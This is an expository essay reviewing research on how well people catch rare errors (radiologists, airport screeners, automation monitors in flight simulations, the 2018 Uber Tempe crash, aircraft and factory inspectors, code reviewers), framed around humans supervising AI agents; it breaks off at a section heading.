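### Radiologists and airport screeners

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that low prevalence explained radiologists' errors. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, which leaves plenty of time to avoid a slip, and in 2003 Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. But Gur's team had used a measure that combines performance across all possible criteria, so a stricter criterion wouldn't have lowered it. In 2008 the team reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as expected from a shift in criterion.

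For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 existing mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening service. They did this over nine months, and each mammogram went to one radiologist. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported that any of them seemed out of place. Nine months after the last mammogram was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where prevalence was 50%.

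The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these numbers give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which a change in criterion alone doesn't explain. If the radiologists had only been stricter in the clinic, their false-alarm rate there should have been about 10%. They may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, but pooling 14 people with different criteria also lowers the computed d', and 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

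The two settings differed in other ways besides prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated there, where the patients seemed real. However, a false alarm in the clinic leads to more tests for a healthy woman, while in the laboratory it has no consequences. By the formula, that alone would justify a looser criterion in the laboratory. Prevalence probably caused much of the difference in misses, but we can't tell from this experiment how much. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would soon notice if half of their patients had cancer.

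*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical smears and among newly trained airport screeners, whom Wolfe studied with Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz in 2013. The screeners' results show that training doesn't remove the effect, but not whether years on the job would.

Covert tests, in which testers try to get banned items through a checkpoint, give a much worse figure for airports. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. This doesn't measure the low-prevalence effect, because there is no comparison with the same items at a higher prevalence. Testers may hide things unusually well, and items can get past the body scanner or the pat-down as well as the X-ray machine. The figure also comes without a false-alarm rate.

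Screeners at real checkpoints see targets more often than the number of bombs and guns suggests. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners also look for other banned items, such as liquids, and that many X-ray machines insert fake weapons into the images of real bags. In one airport study, these fake weapons appeared in 4% of images.

Even a monitor who often finds errors may miss the kinds that hardly ever occur. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so some of the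 gap may reflect a lack of knowledge. A person watching an AI agent would likewise have had the least practice at recognising its rarest mistakes.

### How people learn that errors are rare

People can adjust to low prevalence only if they have some idea of the prevalence. In many laboratory searches, they learn it quickly because the computer shows whether each answer was right. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine how much this feedback matters. Each comparison was between a search with targets in 1% to 30% of displays and one with targets in 40% to 60%.

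People applied a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of the differences between participants, so the shift can't be converted directly into extra misses. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't change reliably, with an average difference of 0.13 and an interval that included zero. The criterion shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices.

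The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the more likely reason. The shift is also so large that missing studies probably wouldn't erase it. The researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence searches had targets in 2% to 5% of displays and few went below 1%, so the analysis provides little evidence about the very low error rates of a dependable machine.

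Feedback after every answer increased the criterion shift by about 0.97 standard deviations, although the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. Some experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback. When people classify one item at a time without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that as one category became rarer, people began to include items they would have left out before. In search tasks, Fleck and Mitroff found a large effect without feedback, but they did show people before each set of displays whether prevalence would be high, medium or low.

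Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in jobs where people rarely learn whether they were right. Real jobs can also mislead people about how common errors are. Someone usually checks the items a monitor reports, which exposes false alarms, but a missed error may look like a correct pass for months. A monitor who catches half of the errors when 1% of items are wrong could therefore come to believe that only 0.5% are. For the monitor with a d' of 3, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, acting on that belief would lower the detection rate from 49% to 40%.

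## Do people check less when automation is reliable?

In the searches for rare tools and cancers, people had to look at every picture themselves. Someone who supervises a machine can skip checking its work, and has a reason to if the machine has worked well for months.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial process plants, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves people mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

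A company installs automatic controls because they do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether they are doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check each decision, only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Operators who rarely take over get out of practice, but they need more skill than usual when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which operators have no time to do when they take over in an emergency.

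She also argued that operators won't monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. If an alarm is added, someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of her own. She cited N. H. Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, which overstates his findings. His participants got worse after half an hour, but only by about 10 percent. Her claim about long periods of good service is harder to assess because it concerns trust in the machine, and the people in Mackworth's clock experiments had no machine they could trust to watch for them.

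### The flight simulation experiments

That claim is hard to test because a more reliable machine also makes fewer errors. If people miss a larger share of them, the cause could be trust in the machine or the low-prevalence effect. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) addressed this by varying both how reliable the machine was and how steady that reliability was.

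Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges. The first two jobs were manual, but a computer did most of the third. When a pointer drifted away from its normal position, the computer usually turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

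Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) for half of the people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People in both groups therefore had to find an average of 4.5 faults per block that the computer missed. Everyone did 12 blocks over four sessions, and the computer caught no faults in the last two blocks.

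The groups didn't differ reliably in the first ten minutes. From the second block on, the variable group caught significantly more of the computer's misses, and its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block. The constant group's rate stayed low. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they practiced without the computer's help, and everyone spent the same time on watch, so neither skill nor time on watch explains the gap.

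*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting the computer's misses when its reliability was constant. But when they had only the gauges to watch, they detected the misses very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. Automation that looks reliable seems to impair detection when people have something else to do.

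In the 1992 results, the clear effect was that people were worse at detecting faults when the computer's reliability stayed constant. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between people whose computer missed seven faults per block and people whose computer missed two. There were probably only about six people at each level, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. People often cite these experiments as evidence that better automation makes for worse monitors, but the 1992 results don't quite show that.

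Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of steady performance from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. People have no chance to form such a view of a computer whose performance keeps changing. The detection rates fit this explanation, but they don't measure what anyone believed about the computer.

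In another experiment in the same report, 18 people supervised one automated task while doing two others by hand. The researchers inserted small irregularities into the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked people to note and report them. They didn't question people after every block, to avoid encouraging them to hunt for irregularities. People reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in the gauges and 25% in fuel management. These are only rough detection rates, because people may have seen some irregularities and forgotten them before the researchers asked.

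### Rarer failures

A computer that misses one fault in eight is far less reliable than the automation in a real cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or more, but they hadn't tested this.

Later experiments tested automation that failed less often. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people monitor an automated system that failed only once, and found that they were less likely to catch the failure if it came late in a half-hour session than if it came early. In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people got worse at detecting failures as the automation became more reliable.

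Both results matter to anyone who supervises reliable automation, but neither shows that trust caused the misses. More time on watch could explain the late misses, and the low-prevalence effect could explain the extra misses at high reliability. The comparison between constant and variable reliability is better evidence about the effect of trust, although the automation failed much more often there.

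A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. They also linked it to automation bias, as when clinicians follow wrong advice from an AI.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis on how much of a job a machine should do. As machines took over more of the work, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they coped worse when the automation failed. This finding is close to Bainbridge's argument, but we can't tell from it what happens when a machine does the same share of the work with fewer errors.

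### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. People have limited attention, and checking one thing leaves less time for others, so they should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

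In the flight simulation, each fault that the computer missed lasted ten seconds. Suppose that one glance at the gauges is enough to spot a fault. Someone who glances every ten seconds will catch them all, while someone who glances every 20 seconds will catch about half. To catch them all, a person has to glance 60 times per block, finding two faults with the better computer, or one per 30 glances, and seven with the worse one, or about one per nine glances.

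Every glance also takes a person's eyes off the target and the fuel tanks. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on those two tasks and to catch any faults the computer missed, but didn't specify how much worse the tracking could get to catch one more fault. Someone who looked every 20 seconds and missed half the faults might have been doing roughly what the researchers asked.

This objection doesn't undermine all of the evidence. The variable group caught many more faults without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If people in the constant group neglected the gauges to do better at those tasks, their scores don't show it. They may have saved effort, which the experiment didn't measure.

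Within the constant group, people with seven faults to find per block did no better than people with two, though they had more reason to look. This also doesn't fit well with the idea that people were dividing their attention well. Neither do the results from the final blocks, in which people had to find all 16 faults themselves. The constant group improved but still didn't reach the variable group's level, perhaps because they weren't told that the computer had stopped working and were slow to realize it.

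The objection is stronger against results like Bailey and Scerbo's, because a person who divided their attention perfectly would also check a more reliable machine less and miss a larger share of its failures. An employer still has reason to expect more misses per failure, but such results don't show that the monitor did anything wrong.

### Paying people to keep checking

An employee may also have good reason to check less than the employer wants. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call one version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep someone checking rises sharply as an AI gets more reliable, because when the AI seldom fails, nearly all the effort of checking goes into output that was fine anyway.

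The simple calculation below shows one reason why it can cost more to have someone check a better AI, even if checking an item takes the same effort whether or not it contains an error. The calculation is only an illustration, not Bastani and Cachon's own model.

Suppose that checking an item costs the employee effort worth c, and that a check always finds an error if there is one. The AI gets a share p of items wrong. The employer can't see whether the employee checked an item, but does find out later if an error got through, and then withholds the payment w for that item. An employee who checks always gets paid and is left with w − c. An employee who approves everything unread gets paid unless the AI was wrong, which gives (1 − p)w on average. Checking is worthwhile for the employee only if

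w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, or w ≥ c/p

If the effort of checking an item is worth 10 cents, the employer has to pay at least $1 per item when 10% of items are wrong, $10 when 1% are and $100 when 0.1% are. The pay has to rise even though the work is no harder, because skipping a check is less risky when errors are rarer and the employee therefore needs more to lose.

The result depends on what the employer can observe and how it can pay. In this example, a bonus of c/p for each error caught would also make checking worthwhile. The employee would earn it on a share p of items, so the average cost would stay at 10 cents per item however reliable the AI became. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the employee would earn only one $100 bonus per thousand items on average. Many people would want extra pay to accept such an irregular income, or would doubt that there were errors to find. If the employer could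 see whether people were checking, it could pay them for that instead.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that even when a person and an AI would do best together, a rational manager might limit or delay the use of AI, let it work unsupervised and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI to keep people engaged. The flight simulation offers little support for choosing a less reliable AI, since people whose computer consistently missed nearly half of the faults were no better at catching them. Bastani and Cachon also favor AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

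### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo, and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat. This was a very pure form of human-on-the-loop supervision, in which a person monitors an automated system and intervenes when necessary.

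The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the operator's duties. She had to watch both the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

Uber's design depended heavily on her doing so. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without warning the operator, because Uber worried about false alarms. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it wouldn't brake hard to soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and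 its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensors and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Car first detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | Software recognizes an emergency and begins its one-second delay |
| About 1 | Operator looks back at the road |
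| 0.2 | Car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Between the first detection and the emergency, the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

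The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

The vigilance decrement, a gradual decline in performance among people who are trying to watch, doesn't explain the Tempe operator's behavior. The streaming began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. That decline did appear in a 2018 experiment by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, in which drivers monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on.

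The NTSB attributed her long distraction to automation complacency. She had good reason to expect an uneventful trip, because she had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. But one case can't show how much of her distraction came from trust in the car rather than from boredom or the appeal of a television show, and some people look at their phones even while driving ordinary cars.

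About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond quickly when the system alerted her to a problem. But when the software failed to recognize what the pedestrian was doing, it gave no warning until it was too late, much as the green light in the flight simulation stayed on when the computer missed a fault.

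Moray and Inagaki's objection is weak in this case. The right number of glances at a gauge may be debatable, but no plausible standard of good checking would allow the operator to watch a television show. The software was still under development, and Uber expected it to fail sometimes and banned phone use. The operator looked down for five seconds before the crash, and at 44 mph the car covered about 100 meters in that time.

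People can monitor automation well in some conditions, so the NTSB's analysis is too sweeping when it says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The students in Thackray and colleagues' air traffic control simulation caught almost every fault, and people in the 1993 experiments did well when the gauges were their only job. Those faults were either visible for a long time or the only thing people had to watch for, while the Tempe operator had a few seconds and something else competing for their attention.

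Uber had given her little reason to resist it. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

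In the pay example, checking became expensive because the employer couldn't see it. Uber could see it, and seldom did.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person's main job was to record unusual events, which the new tablet had made simple enough for the operator to handle alone. The change let Uber run more test cars. But the NTSB pointed out that the second person could have noticed a hazard and would have reminded the operator of her responsibilities. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

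The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

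## How many defects do industrial inspectors catch?

Industrial inspectors miss many defects even though they look directly at each item they check. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives an error rate of 20% to 30% as typical of most inspection tasks. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks have error rates as low as about one in a thousand.

### Search and decision

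Colin Drury, who has studied factory inspection since the 1970s, models the job as two steps. The inspector searches the item until something catches the eye or further looking no longer seems worthwhile. If something does catch the eye, the inspector decides whether it counts as a defect, usually by comparing it with a standard. A defect can therefore get through because the inspector never noticed it, or because the inspector noticed it and judged it acceptable:

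detection rate = share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects that the inspector rejects

If an inspector notices 80% of the defects and correctly rejects 90% of the ones they notice, they catch 72% overall. False alarms happen when an inspector misjudges something they noticed, such as by mistaking a scratch for a crack.

Searching a part for defects has diminishing returns. The eye moves in jumps and takes in detail only in a small area around each stopping point. If each stop has a 10% chance of revealing a particular defect, an inspector will find it 65% of the time with 10 stops and 88% of the time with 20. More stops never raise the chance to 100%, so at some point it makes sense to move on to the next part.

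Drury compared the model's predictions with 11 sets of data. In all but one case, the predictions correlated with the observed hits and false alarms at above 0.8, so they rose and fell with the real rates but did not necessarily match them.

### Cracks in a Boeing 737

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) tested 12 working inspectors from four US airlines. Each spent two days inspecting a retired Boeing 737 and a row of test panels at a hangar run by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

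The panels imitated the riveted seams of a fuselage. They had 117 cracks long enough to show beyond the rivet heads, and 382 places where an inspector could report a crack that wasn't there. The number of cracks reported ranged from 22 to 77.

These totals depend on how many tiny cracks the researchers chose to include, so aviation engineers prefer a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the chance of finding a crack of a given length. Researchers record each crack's length and whether the inspector found it, then fit an S-shaped curve to the results. They usually summarize the curve by the length at which the chance of detection reaches 90%. That length was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for 11 of the inspectors and 0.91 inches for the twelfth. In an earlier study of the same kind of panels, a typical eddy-current inspection, which detects cracks electrically, reached 90% at about 0.10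 inches.

The curve doesn't show false calls. Two inspectors had almost identical curves, but one made 2 false calls and the other made 40. A false call had fairly minor consequences in this setting because it usually meant asking for an eddy-current check.

The researchers also used videotapes to separate search from decision. They counted a search as successful if the inspector paused at a cracked rivet and moved the flashlight or their head for another look. The inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. Three of them reported every cracked rivet they noticed, but noticed only 48% to 60% of the total. These figures may understate search success, since an inspector could have seen a mark and dismissed it without pausing.

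The inspector with the worst curve noticed about as many cracked rivets as his colleagues but reported fewer than half of those he noticed. On the aircraft, he found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws, so the Federal Aviation Administration suggests that the cracks in the panels didn't look the way he expected. Decision errors can also affect a whole workforce. *The Illusion Of Quality*, by Scazzero and Longenecker, describes an experiment at an electronics company in which inspectors accepted a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected.

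The researchers listed 64 flaws on the aircraft, nearly all of them cracks. Adding up their counts gives an average detection rate of 41%. The true rate was probably lower, since most of the flaws were listed only because at least one inspector had found them.

Longer cracks were only slightly easier to find on the aircraft. The estimated crack length for a 50% chance of detection was 0.13 inches on the panels and 4.5 inches on the aircraft (95% confidence interval 2 to 72 inches). A probability-of-detection curve for one kind of crack in one kind of place is therefore of little use for predicting how the same person will do elsewhere.

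Inspectors' expectations seemed to matter more than crack length. Eleven inspectors found a pair of cracks in a spot many of them knew as a chronic problem, and several predicted cracks in such areas before looking. But one inspector, intent on finding a crack he was sure was there, fetched a magnifying glass to look for it and missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches away.

Some recorded misses were deliberate. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another visible crack about five inches above the break. At least one moved on because the whole frame would need repair anyway. Manufacturers and airlines schedule inspections on the assumption that inspectors can find cracks above a certain size. Many of the cracks in this study were smaller than that, so missing one wouldn't necessarily have endangered a flight.

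Professional experience helped only a little on the panels. In a related experiment with 24 aircraft maintenance workers, qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks and the others, mostly mechanics, found 45%.

### Detection at the cost of good parts

Judi See, who led the 1995 meta-analysis of vigilance experiments, later studied inspectors of nuclear weapons parts at Sandia. The plan, described in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), was for inspectors with at least a year's experience to train until they reached 90% accuracy. They would then examine small foil tabs for faults such as tears, creases and misplaced marks, and rate their confidence in each decision. In preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the type of defect.

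*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) gives final results for 82 inspectors and 140 parts. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. If those rates held on a production line where 1% of parts were defective, inspectors would reject about 40 good parts for every defective one they rejected.

*Studies of Visual Inspection*, an older study of people checking computer chips, found nearly the opposite pattern. At one stage of inspection, inspectors accepted 23% of the flawed chips but rejected only 2% of the good ones. The table compares these results with those from two of the aviation tasks, the panels and a set of 98 tie-clips (small brackets inside the 737), 24 of which had cracks. The sensitivity (d') values are rough calculations from the pooled rates.

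| Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons parts | 85% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Computer chips | 77% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Aircraft tie-clips | 70% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Cracks in test panels | 46% | 3% | 1.7 |

The weapons inspectors had the highest detection rate but the lowest sensitivity. If they had rejected only 2% of good parts, a d' of 1.4 implies they would have caught about 26% of the defective ones. Their readiness to reject parts may have been sensible, since a bad part in a nuclear weapon is much worse than a wasted piece of foil. Sensitivity also depends on the parts being inspected, so the table doesn't show that chip inspectors were more skilled.

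### Where the 80% figure comes from

People in manufacturing often say that inspection catches about 80% of defects. They commonly attribute the figure to Joseph Juran, a founder of modern quality control, but the attribution is uncertain. *100% Inspection*, a discussion on a forum for quality professionals, has a question mark after his name in its full title. The blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* attributes a figure of 87% to him.

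See's 2012 review of studies since the 1950s found that error rates of 20% to 30% were common, and she also refers to an "industry average of 80%". See and colleagues credit the 20% to 30% range to Drury and Fox (1975), an edited book of research papers on quality control. The 80% figure is therefore the favourable end of a range that summarises many different tasks, not the result of a single experiment.

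An "error rate" of 20% also includes good parts that inspectors reject, so it doesn't mean they miss 20% of defects. See's review found that misses are more common than false rejections, so the popular version is a reasonable shorthand, but it is a poor prediction for any particular job. Average detection in the table ranges from 46% to 85%, and inspectors differ widely on the same task. On the tie-clips, individual inspectors found between 50% and 88% of the cracks.

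### When defects are rare

Defects were far more common in all of these tests than in a well-run factory. In the 1960s, Douglas Harris found that inspectors became less accurate as defects became rarer, in line with the low-prevalence effect in searches for tools and cancers. Inspectors probably find a larger share of cracked tie-clips in a test where a quarter of the clips are cracked than they would if only one in a thousand were.

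Some production lines now make about one defective item in a million. An inspector who checked 1,000 items a day would come across a defect roughly once every four working years. Drury considers human detection ineffective at that level. Factories instead measure the process. If the average size of a part drifts by a known amount, they can infer, before anyone has found a defect, that defects will become more common. This works better for properties a machine can measure continuously, such as diameter, than for scratches and other blemishes.

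### Inspecting the same part twice

Repeating an inspection can catch defects that were missed the first time. If each inspector catches 80% of the remaining defects, 100 defects fall to 20 after one inspection, 4 after two and fewer than 1 after three. *100% Inspection* discusses this kind of calculation, which assumes that the defects one inspector misses are no harder for the next to find.

The counts from the 737 give a rough estimate of how much a second inspector helps. On average, one inspector found 41% of the listed flaws and a pair found 59%. A pair would have found 65% if the second inspector had been as likely to find the flaws the first one missed as any others. These percentages leave out any cracks that all 12 inspectors missed. There were probably some, because 13 of the 64 listed flaws were each found by only one inspector.

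Having the same person inspect parts again is less promising, because inspectors in *Studies of Visual Inspection* who saw chips again tended to repeat their earlier judgments. A second inspection also adds false alarms if either inspector can reject a part. Two people who each wrongly reject 4% of good parts could together reject nearly 8% of them.

See tested having a second inspector re-examine only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results suggested that this might help, but the final analysis showed that it was neither effective nor efficient. Drury's model suggests one reason. An inspector who never notices a doubtful mark may be quite confident that the part is good, in which case the second inspector would not re-examine it.

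### Automated inspection and written standards

Automation changes which of the two steps, search and decision, people do. In baggage screening, a machine can help with the search and leave the decision to a person. If a machine both finds and rejects defective parts, the inspector supervises it, watching for malfunctions and perhaps spot-checking the output. See and colleagues warn that this makes vigilance problems worse.

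The division of work matters because a person who sees only what the machine has flagged can't catch what it missed. If the machine flags 90% of the defects and the person correctly rejects 95% of those, the pair catches about 86%. In 1983 Drury and M. A. Sinclair tested an automated system for finding flaws in jet engine bearings and concluded that neither unaided people nor full automation was effective. A later study by Drury and other colleagues found that people and machines together usually did better than either alone.

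Even then, the person knows what counts as a defect. See's inspectors had a list of eight kinds of defect and rules for borderline cases, such as how large a fold in the foil could be. The airline inspectors had job cards that named the area to inspect and sometimes included a drawing of a typical crack. One inspector said such a drawing had led him to a partly hidden crack that only four others found.

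A developer watching an AI agent has no comparable list of errors. Whether deleting a folder is an error, for example, depends on what the folder contains and what the job required, and nobody can write that down in advance for every step an agent might take.

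## How many defects do code reviewers catch?

Code reviewers also work without a complete list of errors, but they have more time than someone watching an agent. In code review, a developer reads a change, called a pull request, that a colleague wants to make to the team's shared code. The reviewer can comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it. Once it is approved, someone merges it into the shared code. A fault in the change stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants to look.

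Researchers have two main ways to measure how many defects reviewers catch. They can plant defects in some code and count how many the reviewers find, which gives a true detection rate for those defects. Or they can compare the defects that reviewers caught with those that surfaced after release. The second method tends to overstate the detection rate because it leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet. If reviewers caught 60 defects, users later ran into 40, and another 100 remain unnoticed, the method gives a rate of 60% when the true rate is 30%.

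### Short programs and spreadsheets

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 74 people look for 34 faults in four short programs. Thirty-two of the people were professional programmers at NASA and one of its contractors, and the rest were students. Most of the faults were mistakes programmers had made while writing the code.

Each person examined three programs, using a different method on each. In code reading, they worked out from the code alone what the program did and compared that with its specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification, ran the program and checked the output. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the program run at least once, and only then compared the output with the specification.

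On average, people found 50% of the faults in a program. They found 54% by reading, about 55% by functional testing and 41% by structural testing. The professionals found the most faults by reading, 16 percentage points more than the average of the other two methods, even though they were more used to functional testing and the code had no comments. Individuals found anywhere from none of the faults to all of them.

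People who ran the programs could miss a fault because their inputs never triggered it or because they didn't notice the wrong output. On average, their inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and they noticed 70% of those.

The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults people found, although the most expert group found more than the juniors.

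These were favorable conditions for finding faults. There was about one fault for every 25 lines, everyone knew there were faults to find, and people spent an average of more than three hours on each program. They missed half the faults, but not because faults were rare or because they trusted the author to be reliable.

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) measured how well people find errors in spreadsheet formulas, which are also a kind of code. Sixty students each looked for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet and then inspected it again in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If the three members of a group had missed errors independently, they would have found 95% between them (1 − 0.37³), so they tended to miss the same ones. Some of the groups' gain may have come from looking at the spreadsheet a second time.

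### Planted security flaws

Security flaws are harder to catch because the program can still work well for ordinary users. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws that an attacker could exploit. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

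The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this if they differed more in how readily they reported a vulnerability (their criterion) than in how well they could tell real ones from false ones (their sensitivity).

The weak effect of experience is compatible with the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which advanced programmers found far more silent defects than beginners, because years on the job are a crude measure of whether someone knows about a particular kind of flaw. For example, a developer with ten years of experience may never have worked on software that stores passwords.

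*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether telling reviewers what to look for helps. 150 people, most of them experienced developers, were asked to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers learned to break long ago.

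Some reviewers got no special instructions. The researchers told the others to look for security problems and also gave some of them a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with the seven items relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
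| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, one sentence of instructions raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, a large effect for such a small change. Braz and colleagues describe this as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure compares odds (flaws found for each one missed). The detection rate was about four and a half times as high with the instructions as without them.

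The checklists made no reliable difference, even though both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws. Detection rates alone can't show whether the instructions made reviewers better at recognizing flaws or just more willing to object. About two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment didn't finish it, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

### Why rest doesn't cure every miss

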